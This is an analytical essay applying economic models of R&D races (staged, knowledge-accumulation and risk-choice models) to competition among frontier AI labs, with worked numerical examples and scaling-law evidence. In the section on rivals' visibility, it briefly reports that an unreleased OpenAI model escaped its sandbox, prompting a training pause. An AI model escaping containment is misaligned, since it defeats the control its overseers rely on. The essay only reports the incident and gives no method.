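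Both competitors keep racing only if they are unsure which of them is stronger. Osborne suggested that doubt about a rival's costs could keep them both in the race, and doubt about the technology can too. In Harris and Vickers's *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. In Fudenberg and colleagues' two-stage model, a follower can jump ahead by making a preliminary discovery first.

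### Can rivals see inside each other's labs?

Outsiders can test a model once a firm releases it, but much of the race happens before then. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Rivals could learn from the news that the model existed, and perhaps guess from the escape that it was capable, but they had no benchmark scores to compare with their own.

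Firms sometimes disclose their plans. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company's next big training run, planned for November, would start in January (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Until then, a rival that assumed the run was under way could have been wrong for most of a month.

When firms are close, even a short delay in learning of a rival's progress matters. The two-point ECI gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. If each firm learns of the other's internal progress two months late, that gap is small enough for the follower to keep competing, and the lag model predicts hard racing between them. Hidden progress therefore rules out epsilon-preemption, but a follower still quits if it falls far enough behind.

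### Early exits and calm leaders

A modeller who assumes steady accumulation where its conditions don't hold will predict that followers drop out early and that the leader then slows to the pace of a firm with no rivals. Neither prediction fits AI well so far. Chinese developers have trailed the American frontier since 2023 but are still releasing models. Anthropic was behind on the ECI while OpenAI was setting most of the records, and Anthropic responded by multiplying its spending.

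A leader that slows down is weak evidence for the model unless its rivals have given up. The firms in these models seek profit and care only about the prize, so they would slow down once the threat had gone. OpenAI slowed in August 2026 because of a safety incident. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was to improve its security and the alignment of its AI models, and Amodei moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment. Both companies slowed with rivals close behind, and no competitor had just left the race.

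The same mistake can affect policy. Anthropic has argued that democracies should secure "a commanding lead by 2028" and so avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race with China. The lag model partly supports this, since ties are its most dangerous position for anyone who wants restraint. But in that model, a two-step lead calms the race only because the follower stops. A government that thought losing was unacceptable might keep racing however far behind it was, and a leader that slowed down would then be giving up its lead.

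## Letting the firm behind overtake

Dividing the race into stages lets a firm that is behind overtake the leader. Each firm must finish one stage before starting the next, and each stage takes a random length of time, so a follower can be lucky while the leader is stuck. There is little room for overtaking in a memoryless race, where no firm is ever ahead, or in a race of steady accumulation, where a firm that falls behind usually gives up.

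### Winning the first stage

Fudenberg and colleagues modeled a race in which a firm must first make a preliminary discovery, such as finding a method that works in principle, and then turn it into a patentable design. A firm's hazard rate rises with its experience in the first stage and stays at $\theta$ in the second. Firms can't change their pace, but they can quit, and everyone learns of a preliminary discovery immediately.

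Let $V$ be the value of the patent, $c$ the running cost and $r$ the discount rate. A firm alone in the second stage expects to make $M$, and two firms that have both reached it expect to make $D$ each:

$$M = \frac{\theta V - c}{r + \theta} \qquad\qquad D = \frac{\theta V - c}{r + 2\theta}$$

Suppose the patent is worth 100, research costs 2 a month in either stage, and there is no discounting. The second-stage hazard rate is 5 per cent a month, so $M$ is 60 and $D$ is 30. In the first stage, a newcomer has a 3 per cent chance a month of completing it, which rises to 5 per cent after a year of experience. If two firms started level and neither ever quit, each would expect to lose about 7.

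But the loser of the first stage does quit. Once B has made the preliminary discovery, A would pay 2 a month for a 5 per cent chance of reaching a position worth 30, and that chance is worth only 1.5. The first stage is therefore a race for a prize of 60.

Now suppose A has searched for a year without success when B starts. B has a 42 per cent chance of making the preliminary discovery first. B expects to gain 2.3 by competing and A expects to gain 11.5, so both compete. In the one-stage race, B quit despite having a 48 per cent chance of winning, because it could never become the favourite. Here B can leapfrog A and become the favourite by making the preliminary discovery first, and A would then quit.

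The follower doesn't always stay in the race. If long experience raised a firm's first-stage hazard rate to 8 per cent, that firm would carry on even after losing the first stage, since an 8 per cent chance of 30 is worth 2.4. Beating such a rival to the preliminary discovery would be worth about 42 rather than 60, because the rival would stay in the race. The follower's reward for winning the first stage therefore shrinks as the leader gains experience. Depending on the numbers, the follower quits at the start, quits once the leader is so experienced that losing the first stage wouldn't drive it out, or stays in unless the leader finishes the first stage early.

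### Why the leader works harder

Firms in that model have only one speed. Grossman and Shapiro (1985), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, let them choose. Their race has two equally difficult stages, and in each stage firms pay by the month and pick a hazard rate, as in Lee and Wilde's model. A firm raises its effort until the cost of a little more hazard equals the value of its next discovery. For the leader, the follower, and two firms level in the second stage, that gives

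$$c'(h_{\text{ahead}}) = V - V_{\text{ahead}}$$

$$c'(h_{\text{behind}}) = V_{\text{level}} - V_{\text{behind}}$$

$$c'(h_{\text{level}}) = V - V_{\text{level}}$$

where $c(h)$ is the monthly cost of hazard rate $h$, and each $V$ with a label is what that position is worth. The leader's next discovery wins the prize, whereas the follower's only brings it level.

The table shows the model's solution for a prize of 100, a discount rate of 1 per cent a month and a monthly cost of $700h^2$, with no fixed costs.

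| Position | Hazard rate (% a month) | Spending a month | Value of the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level, both in the first stage | 2.5 | 0.43 | 15.8 |
| Ahead | 3.5 | 0.88 | 50.5 |
| Behind | 1.8 | 0.22 | 4.8 |
| Level, both in the second stage | 5.0 | 1.78 | 29.4 |

The leader gains about 50 from its next discovery and the follower about 25, so the leader works twice as hard. If the follower catches up, each firm would gain about 71 from the next discovery, so both work harder.

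Grossman and Shapiro proved that in their model the leader always works harder than the follower, and that both work harder still if the follower draws level. The effect of one firm first pulling ahead is less certain. The new leader is encouraged by being closer to the prize, but its rival may be discouraged, which lets the leader relax. In most of their simulations in which the follower stayed in the race, the leader sped up. The follower never sped up in the simulations, although they could construct an example in which it would. The follower was most likely to quit if fixed costs were large or the prize was small.

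Harris and Vickers (1987) found the same pattern. In their main model, which is like a tug-of-war, only the gap between the firms matters. In a second model, which tracks each firm's progress separately, they needed extra conditions to get the same results.

Economists call this pattern increasing dominance. In the example, a follower that worked as hard as the leader would win 25 per cent of the time, since it would have to make the next discovery and then win an even contest. Because the leader works twice as hard, the follower's chance of overtaking falls to 17 per cent.

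The leader might also do better by selling its result. With the numbers in the table, the two firms are worth 55.3 together when one is ahead and 58.8 when they are level in the second stage. Any fee between about 21 and 25 would leave both better off, although they would then race much harder. Grossman and Shapiro found that such a deal isn't always profitable, because the extra competition can cost more than the follower saves by not repeating the leader's work. If the follower got the result from a leak or a published paper, the race would speed up in the same way, but the leader would get no fee.

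### When know-how does part of the work

Within each stage, Grossman and Shapiro's model is still memoryless. Doraszelski took the opposite approach. His race has a single discovery, but past work raises the chance of making it:

$$h = \lambda u + \gamma z^{\psi}, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = u - \delta z$$

Here $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are again the weights on current effort $u$ and accumulated knowledge $z$. Effort raises the chance of a discovery today and also adds to the stock of knowledge. If $\psi$ is 1, each unit of knowledge helps as much as the last. If $\psi$ is 2, doubling the stock quadruples its contribution. Firms lose knowledge at rate $\delta$ as experienced staff leave.

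With $\gamma$ at zero the model is memoryless, so neither firm has a reason to outspend the other. With $\gamma$ above zero, a firm chooses its effort so that

$$c'(u) = \lambda\,(P - V) + \frac{\partial V}{\partial z}$$

Here $P$ is the winner's prize, $V$ is the value of still being in the race, and the last term is the value of a little more knowledge. A firm with a large stock of knowledge has a good chance of winning even if it does nothing today. Its $V$ is already high, so it gains less from winning now and can ease off. Doraszelski calls this the pure knowledge effect.

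He had to solve the model numerically, for 1,458 combinations of assumptions. When $\psi$ was 1, the follower always spent more than the leader. When $\psi$ was 2, the follower did so throughout the race in only 13 per cent of cases, because increasing returns give the leader a reason to keep building. More often the follower spent less at first, and could outspend the leader only once it had built up a fair amount of knowledge. Even so, the knowledge gap always closed in 68 per cent of those cases, partly because a large stock of knowledge loses more to forgetting than a small one.

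A firm can be on course to catch up in knowledge and still be likely to lose the race. In one of his examples with $\psi$ at 1, the leader starts with one and a half times the stock of knowledge that both firms would eventually settle at, and the follower starts with none. The follower has a 14 per cent chance of winning if the race ends almost at once, and a 28 per cent chance across races of every length. The leader can let the gap close because it loses fairly little by doing so.

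The two models also differ on when competition is fiercest. In Grossman and Shapiro's model, it is fiercest when both firms have reached the second stage. In Doraszelski's, with $\psi$ at 1, two firms with a given total of knowledge spend most when they hold unequal shares of it. A government that wanted to calm a race by widening the lead would need to know which model fits that race.

The disagreement arises because a lead means something different in each model. In a staged race, the leader's next discovery is worth more than the follower's. In Doraszelski's race, the next discovery wins the prize for whichever firm makes it, but the leader is more likely to make it without further effort.

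### Experiments and know-how at an AI lab

For an AI lab, $u$ would be the experiments it is running now, including the compute and staff time they use. The stock $z$ would be what earlier experiments left behind: code, training recipes, records of what failed, and the judgement of people who have trained large models. Forgetting would include staff leaving, and recipes going out of date when the lab changes its basic method.

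In another reading from Doraszelski, which suits long training runs, $u$ is the experiments a firm starts and $z$ is those still in progress. Suppose a lab has ten unfinished runs, a fifth of them finish each month, and one in 20 finished runs succeeds. Its hazard rate is then 10 per cent a month. Stopping new runs today would leave that rate unchanged at first, because the discovery could still come from work already under way.

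Doraszelski's formula adds effort and know-how together, which is harder to defend for AI. It allows a lab with enough know-how to make the discovery without running any new experiments. But a training recipe is of little use without computers to try it on, and a large cluster achieves less when its staff don't know what to try. Multiplying effort by know-how would probably be more realistic. If the leader has twice the follower's know-how, each experiment then adds twice as much to its chance of success. This can outweigh the leader's smaller gain from winning now, and Doraszelski expected a multiplicative rule to shift the results towards increasing dominance.

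His model also leaves out spillovers. If a follower learns from the leader, its stock grows faster than it would from its own effort alone, and it may catch up without working harder than the leader.

### Evidence from experiments and disk drives

In 2001, Zizzo tested Harris and Vickers's model in a laboratory experiment with 36 people acting as firms. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little way behind, and the race did not become more like a monopoly as the gap widened. Tied players invested more near the end, as the theory predicts, but players in general invested more as they progressed, so this may have had little to do with rivalry. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

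A larger and more recent experiment points the other way. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had 94 people play 470 races. In each round a player could advance by zero, one or two points, and the first to reach 16 won. If both invested, each got an extra point from the other's research. On a scale from zero to two, average effort was about 1.7 for players who were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Players who started ahead won about 95 per cent of the time.

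That is the ordering Grossman and Shapiro derived, but the experiment didn't test their model, because progress in it was certain. It was based on Fudenberg and colleagues' model of delayed observation, with shared research added. In that theory, a player who starts two or more points behind spends nothing. Followers in the experiment kept spending, at nearly half the maximum rate, and mostly lost. The experiment therefore supports increasing dominance better than early exit.

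Evidence from industry is closer to catch-up behaviour. Lerner's *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (1997) found that disk drive makers behind the technological leader innovated more. The pattern held after he controlled for differences in technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering and leaving the industry. It was weaker among firms that made drives for their own computers, and when there were many entrants. Strategic rivalry should matter less in both cases, which makes it more likely that rivalry caused the pattern. Doraszelski cites similar findings for high-end computers, where firms that fell behind the frontier tried to catch up.

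These findings fit his model, but they also fit a simpler explanation. A leader that releases a better drive takes many of the sales from its own older drive, whereas a follower takes them from the leader. Igami (2013) estimated the size of this effect among disk-drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms had strong reasons to move first and lower costs than entrants, but they adopted new products more slowly. Reluctance to undercut their existing products explained at least 51 per cent of the delay.

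How far Lerner's result applies to AI depends partly on this reluctance. A leading lab's new model also replaces its old one, but if the market is growing quickly, many sales will be to new customers or for new uses. The lab then has less to protect than a disk-drive maker had, and so less reason to let a follower innovate first. The pure knowledge effect might apply better, but only if know-how can replace current experiments, which seems doubtful for AI.

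A more useful similarity is that disk-drive makers could sell a product that was behind the best one, and AI labs can too. These sales can keep a follower in the race whether progress comes in stages or accumulates steadily. If the sales depend on staying close to the frontier, they also give the follower a reason to work harder when it falls behind.

Evidence from patents suggests that rivals often persist. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified patent races by looking for pairs of applications filed at nearly the same time, in which an examiner had rejected claims in the later one because the earlier one already covered them. They found 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in such a race. Both firms in these races had got far enough to file, but the method can't count races in which one firm quit early.

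### How many stages, and how large

To make a lead matter without settling the race, a modeller has to choose the number of stages. A one-stage race is memoryless, while in a race with very many small stages, luck averages out and progress is almost steady. Suppose A is halfway to the finish, B is at the start, and both complete equal stages at the same constant average rate. A wins 75 per cent of the time if the race has two stages, 81 per cent if it has four, 91 per cent if it has ten and 97 per cent if it has 20. A's lead is always half the race, so a modeller can make it look fragile or nearly safe by dividing the work differently.

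The leader's chance of winning also depends on how long each stage takes. Suppose the whole race takes an average of 24 months of work, divided into two stages, and A has finished the first while B has not. If the first stage takes 20 months on average and the second takes four, A wins 92 per cent of the time at equal effort. If the first takes four and the second 20, A wins only 58 per cent of the time, because B will probably catch up before A finishes. A modeller therefore can't learn much about an AI lab's lead by counting its breakthroughs without also knowing how long a rival would need to repeat them and how much work remains.

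The modeller also has to decide what a firm carries from one stage to the next. Fudenberg and colleagues assumed that experience in the first stage does not help in the second. That assumption might suit a change of method that makes old training recipes useless, but a lab would still have its computers, its data and most of its staff. Patent races give some evidence that an advantage lasts. Thompson and Kuhn found that winners were 11 per cent more likely than losers to do related research afterwards, and did 14 per cent more of it. Some of that advantage probably came from the patent itself, which AI labs usually lack, rather than from know-how.

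Dividing the race into stages can let the firm behind overtake, but it may no longer do so if know-how carries over from one stage to the next. In the two-stage example, B was willing to start a year late because A would quit if B made the preliminary discovery first. Suppose instead that A's know-how would give it an 8 per cent chance of success each month in the second stage, against B's 5 per cent. Reaching that stage would then be worth 46 to A rather than 30, enough for A to keep going even if B made the preliminary discovery first. That discovery would be worth only about 42 to B, less than the cost of looking for it, so B would never start.

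## Choosing between reliable scaling and risky research

In the models so far, firms choose how hard to work and the modeller decides how much luck there is. An AI company has some control over both, because it can choose between spending on a larger version of a method it already understands and spending on research that might produce a better method or nothing. *The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) describes a choice between buying many chips at the start, for gains that a scaling law predicts, and funding work on efficiency, whose gains are harder to foresee. With Lu's scaling exponent for large language models, 0.048, ten times the training compute lowers a model's error by only about 10 per cent.

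The better option depends partly on a firm's position in the race. If two firms advance at the same steady pace, the one in front wins, so the one behind needs a less predictable approach.

### A safe route and a risky one

Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, built this choice into a race between two firms. (A Hail Mary is a long, desperate throw at the end of an American football game.) At every moment each firm sees both positions, decides whether to stay in, and picks one of two routes. Firm $i$'s progress $k_i$ then changes by

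$$dk_i = (1 + a_i \pi)\,dt + a_i \sigma\, dw_i$$

Here $dt$ is a short stretch of time and $dk_i$ is the firm's progress in it. The firm chooses $a_i$, which is 0 on the safe route and 1 on the risky one. Progress on the safe route has a constant speed of 1, so if time is measured in months, a unit of progress is a month of safe work. The risky route has an average speed of $1 + \pi$, where $\pi$ can be negative. Its luck is represented by $dw_i$, a stream of small random pushes, forward or back, that are independent between the firms, and $\sigma$ sets the size of that luck. Because the pushes partly cancel, over $T$ months they typically add up to $\sigma\sqrt{T}$ rather than $\sigma T$. If $\sigma$ is 1, a firm that spends four months on the risky route typically ends up about two months of safe work ahead of or behind the average for that route.

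Staying in the contest costs a firm $c$ a month, and a firm that leaves cannot return. Only the firm in front can win, which it does at hazard rate $\lambda$, and the winner takes a prize $P$. Both firms discount the future at rate $r$. Liu calls the ratio $\phi = \lambda P / c$ the profitability of the contest. It has to be above 1, or even the leader would lose money.

### Why the follower gambles

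A follower that stays in the race must take the risky route, however slow that route is on average. If it took the safe route, the leader could do the same and the gap would never change. The follower would then pay $c$ a month with no chance of winning, so it would do better to quit.

The leader has more to lose from being caught than it has to gain from a longer lead, so it takes the risky route only if that route is faster. Liu finds three equilibria, depending on how much faster. The return is low if $\pi$ is zero or negative, and the leader then always plays safe. The return is high if

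$$\frac{\pi}{\sigma} \ge \frac{\sqrt{r+\lambda}}{2}\, f(\phi)$$

where $f$ rises from 0 towards 1 as the contest becomes more profitable. Both firms then gamble all the time. If the return is positive but below that threshold, the leader plays safe when the race is close and gambles when the follower is close to quitting. At that point a lucky month would drive the follower out for good, while an unlucky one would still leave the leader well in front.

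The table gives solutions to Liu's equations for an invented case. The prize is 100, staying in the race costs 2 a month, the leader's hazard rate is 5 per cent a month, the discount rate is 1 per cent a month and $\sigma$ is 1. The follower gambles in every row until it quits.

| Average speed of the risky route | What the leader does | Lag at which the follower quits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays safe | 1.7 months |
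| 0.5 | Plays safe | 2.1 months |
| 1 | Plays safe | 2.9 months |
| 1.05 | Plays safe until 1.9 months ahead, then gambles | 3.6 months |
| 1.1 or more | Gambles | 4.2 months |

In the top row, the follower chooses a route on which it makes no progress on average, because it might still get lucky and pass the leader. In the bottom row, making the risky route even faster wouldn't keep the follower in the race any longer, because both firms would speed up equally.

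Liu showed that each equilibrium is the only one of its kind that satisfies the standard equations for this sort of game, but did not determine whether there are others that don't satisfy them.

### Without the gamble, the follower leaves

When the two routes have the same average speed, Liu's equations give a simple formula for the lag $k^*$ at which the follower quits:

$$k^* = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(r+\lambda)}}\,\cosh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\phi + \sqrt{\phi^2+8}}{4}\right)$$

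The lag at which the follower leaves is proportional to $\sigma$. In the example, when $\sigma$ is 1 the follower stays until it is 2.9 months behind. When $\sigma$ is 0.5 it stays until it is 1.5 months behind, and when $\sigma$ is 0.1, nine days. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, so does $k^*$, and the model reduces to epsilon-preemption, where the follower leaves at the smallest lag. This agrees with Fudenberg and colleagues' argument that a follower stays only if it can hope to become the favourite, which in this model it can do only by taking the risky route.

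A larger prize makes the follower more persistent. If the prize were 400 rather than 100, the follower would not quit until it was 6.7 months behind. A higher hazard rate for the leader has a mixed effect, because it makes the lead more valuable but leaves the follower less time to take it. Raising that rate from 5 to 15 per cent a month moves the quitting point from 2.9 to 3.6 months, but at 40 per cent it falls to 3.3.

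The rules that only the leader can win and that the loser gets nothing are too strict for AI, and Liu relaxes both in an extension. Suppose the follower also has a 1 per cent chance of winning each month, and the loser gets a second prize. The follower then expects to earn 1 a month from its own chance of winning, plus 5 per cent of the second prize from the leader's 5 per cent chance. If the second prize is above 20, this covers the follower's costs and it never quits. A second prize, such as sales of the second-best AI model, needn't make the follower cautious, since it still gains by taking the lead.

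### When neither firm can quit

Anderson and Cabral (2007), in *Go for broke or play it safe?*, study a race with no exit, in which each firm continuously earns a profit that depends on how far ahead or behind it is. Each firm chooses how much luck affects its progress but can't change its average speed. Patient firms play safe when they are far enough ahead and take risks when they are far enough behind, much as in Liu's low-return case.

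The two models differ when the race is close. In Liu's model, if the risky route is no faster on average, a leader chooses the safe route as soon as it is ahead. Anderson and Cabral give a condition under which both firms choose the risky route while neither is far ahead. In an earlier version of the paper, Anderson and Cabral (2004) point out that one firm then quickly becomes dominant, because when both firms take risks, the gap between them soon widens.

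A leader that takes risks while its rival is far behind and in no danger of quitting would be evidence against both models, at least where the risky route is no faster. Risk-taking by a leader whose rival is close behind would fit Anderson and Cabral's model.

Firms can also choose investment and risk together. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, a two-stage model with two firms, the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to choose the riskier path. So a leader that spends more on research than its rivals isn't necessarily taking more risk.

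AI has more than two serious competitors, so the leader has to worry about whichever rival gets luckiest. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) models investment funds competing for rank over several periods. All the funds start by taking as much risk as they can, and in the last period only the leader cuts back, if its lead is large enough. The paper's fund data support this, as leaders with large leads became more cautious, which explained the pattern better than followers becoming bolder.

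Risk-taking also doesn't always rise with distance from the top. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero observed what professional competitors attempted separately from how well they did. Competitors just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those further back took less. In Liu's model, a firm that far behind would have dropped out.

Players in the laboratory AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also responded to their position. A safe choice moved a player one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often, while being behind led players to keep choosing it. But the unsafe option was always faster, and its risk was a loss borne only by the player who chose it, not slow progress. The experiment is therefore better evidence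 about cutting corners on safety than about betting on new methods.

### Taking a different path from the leader

A follower may need to take a different research path from the leader even if every path is equally risky. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) models two firms with fixed budgets that choose between two paths in each period. The firms succeed or fail together if they choose the same path, and independently if they choose different ones.

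Suppose path A has a 30 per cent chance of moving a firm one step forward and path B has a 25 per cent chance. If both firms take path A, the gap between them can't change. If the leader takes A and the follower takes B, the follower gains a step on the leader 17.5 per cent of the time and loses one 22.5 per cent of the time. The gap grows on average, but the follower has a chance to close it.

The leader therefore wants to choose the same path as the follower, while the follower wants to choose a different one. Neither sees the other's choice, so in equilibrium both randomize between the paths to avoid being predictable. The follower picks the less promising path more often than the leader does, so the leader tends to pull further ahead even though both firms make the same effort, a pattern called increasing dominance.

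Cabral proved the result for cases where the paths are nearly equally promising and the leader is far enough ahead. If one path is much better, both firms take it. He doubted that the result would hold for more than two firms. He compared the problem to sailing, where the leader in a two-boat race can match its rival's moves, but a boat leading a whole fleet cannot match every rival's.

An AI leader may be able to copy a rival's method after seeing it work, which the firms in Cabral's model can't do. Cabral conjectured that letting the leader see its rival's choice first would strengthen the leader's dominance. This makes secrecy valuable to a follower with an unusual idea.

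### The odds of losing a three-month lead

How much luck would it take to overturn a typical AI lead? Suppose, purely for illustration, that labs A and B have the same average speed, that A is $G$ months ahead, and that each lab's progress has independent continuous noise of size $\sigma$. The chance that B draws level at some point in the next $T$ months is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{-G}{\sigma\sqrt{2T}}\right)$$

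The formula has a 2 inside the square root because luck at both labs changes the gap, and a 2 in front because B, once level, is as likely to finish behind as ahead. B's chance of closing a three-month lead within a year is 22 per cent if $\sigma$ is 0.5 months per root month, and 54 per cent if it is 1. B's chance of being ahead at the end of the year is half that, 11 or 27 per cent.

If A chooses reliable scaling and only B chooses risky research, $\sqrt{2T}$ becomes $\sqrt{T}$. The chance that B draws level falls from 22 to 8 per cent at the lower noise level and from 54 to 39 per cent at the higher one. A can reduce this chance by avoiding risk, but it can't control how much risk B takes.

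Breakthroughs give a different picture. Suppose progress is otherwise steady, and breakthroughs worth six months reach each lab independently at 5 per cent a month. B overtakes A if it gets the first one. The chance of that happening within the year is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2 \times 0.05 \times 12}\right) \approx 35\%$$

A five-month lead would be no safer than a three-month one, because a single breakthrough would still put B ahead. With continuous noise, the longer lead would cut B's chance from 22 to 4 per cent, or from 54 to 31. The value to A of two extra months therefore depends on whether its rivals' random gains are small or large.

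With the same numbers, a gamble can make sense even when it is slower on average. Suppose B gives up half its steady speed to get its 5 per cent monthly chance of a breakthrough, while A keeps to the safe route. B's average speed falls to 0.8. On the safe route B would never catch A, but with the gamble it has a 29 per cent chance of doing so within a year. Most of that chance comes in the first six months, because after that B is more than six months behind and one breakthrough is no longer enough.

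### What AI companies have done

Many new labs look like Liu's followers. The best-known example is Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research. Globes reported in *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) that SSI was thought to be working on a model that keeps learning while people use it, although much of that account was rumour.

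Others have made similar bets. In *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*, O'Brien (2026) describes researchers leaving language models for world models, which learn how a physical environment behaves. One of these researchers is Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to start his own lab. Lorica (2026), in *What Comes After Transformers?*, interviews the chief executive of Pathway, a company looking to replace the transformer, the design behind today's language models. 机器之心 (2026) reports in *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* that Jerry Tworek, once a leading believer in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, left to work on new architectures.

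Investors have put $94.3 billion into 119 research-first labs since 2024, according to a count by the venture capital firm Leonis Capital that 新浪科技 reported in *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). That averages nearly $800 million per lab, and most of the labs have no revenue. However, some work on robots or scientific discovery and aren't clearly in the same race as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The established companies fit the prediction less well. When Anthropic was behind, it bought far more compute. OpenAI was already one of the leaders when it released the first reasoning model, which changed the method as well as the scale. Meta kept developing its own general-purpose models after LeCun left, and released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, around the same time as GPT-5.6 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Releases are only partial evidence, since a company can sell one kind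 of model while its researchers explore another.

Even the new labs may not be choosing risky research for Liu's reason. In his model both routes cost the same, but an AI lab needs far more money to compete on scale. SSI's total funding is more than $7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every nine weeks. A lab with SSI's budget could hardly have won by scaling a standard method, regardless of its attitude to risk.

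Many of the founders also seem to think their route is better on average, not just riskier. Louis Castricato, who gave up a doctorate on language models to start a world-model company, told O'Brien that fundamental research on language models was essentially over. Liu's follower, by contrast, would take the risky route even if it knew that route was worse on average. If the founders are right about the returns, the leaders should be exploring new methods too, and such research isn't a sign of desperation.

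SSI also shows that a lab can pursue risky research first and scale later. In July 2026 it made a deal with Nvidia to increase its compute about tenfold, and Sutskever said it had "research that is worthy of scaling up". A lab may bet on a method while it is small and then need much more compute to find out whether it works.

On this evidence, Liu's model describes new entrants better than established followers, though cost and conviction could also plausibly explain what entrants do. A better test would compare labs with similar budgets to see whether those that fell behind moved money towards unproven methods. Published accounts rarely give enough detail for this. Downing's breakdown of Anthropic's compute bill, for example, doesn't separate exploratory research from preparing the next large training run.

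A large lab can scale one method while its small teams try others, so a modeller can still make the choice more realistic by letting $a_i$ be a share of the budget instead of all or nothing. In Liu's equation, a lab that puts half its budget into the risky route has half the noise. If both labs in the illustration did that, $\sigma$ would fall from 1 to 0.5, and B's chance of catching A within the year would fall from 54 to 22 per cent.

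## Measuring how predictable the returns to compute are

In Liu's model, a firm on the safe route advances at a constant speed, with no randomness. An AI firm's closest equivalent is a larger training run with a method it already knows. But extra compute helps the firm in a race only if it lowers the AI model's error, the lower error improves performance on tasks, and customers pay for the improvement. Firms can predict the error well, task performance less well, and revenue hardly at all.

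### Compute and error

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of one. If it gives probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, its error on that token, called the loss, is $-\ln p$. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes at OpenAI and found that the average loss fell as a power of each input, provided the others weren't in short supply:

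$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text, and $C$ is the training compute, allocated optimally. $N_c$, $D_c$ and $C_c$ are fitted constants.

With an exponent of 0.05, using ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or 0.89, which cuts it by 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, about a million times. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes nearly nine years.

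These formulas have no floor, although nobody could predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added one:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by the limited amount of text. The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

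Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens of text takes roughly $6ND$ operations, so a firm has to divide its compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised a firm with ten times the compute to make its model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" tested its formula for predicting loss with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute would lower that to 1.86, which removes 29 per cent of the loss above the formula's floor but only 4 per cent of the total. This means the probability the model typically gives to the correct token would rise from 14.4 to 15.5 per cent.

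Chinchilla beat Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute. Epoch AI scores Chinchilla at 111 and Gopher at 104 in an extended version of its index, though with wide margins of error. Seven points was about ten months of progress at the pace of the time. The better scaling law was itself an algorithmic advance, because firms could use it to get more from the same compute.

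In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data extracted from one of the original paper's charts. They estimated the floor at 1.82 and $\beta$ at 0.37, which reduces the gain from using ten times as much compute at Chinchilla's size to about 3 per cent. Lu recounts that other researchers extended the laws to cover the cost of serving a model, lower-precision arithmetic, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token.

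Despite these revisions, a firm can predict the loss from one method very well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute.

### Error and task performance

Task performance is harder to predict. In the same report, OpenAI said it had predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a subset of coding problems from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute. But it described another task on which larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39 per cent of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the scaling pattern.

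Part of the trouble is that a benchmark is sensitive only over a limited range. A common way to model the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

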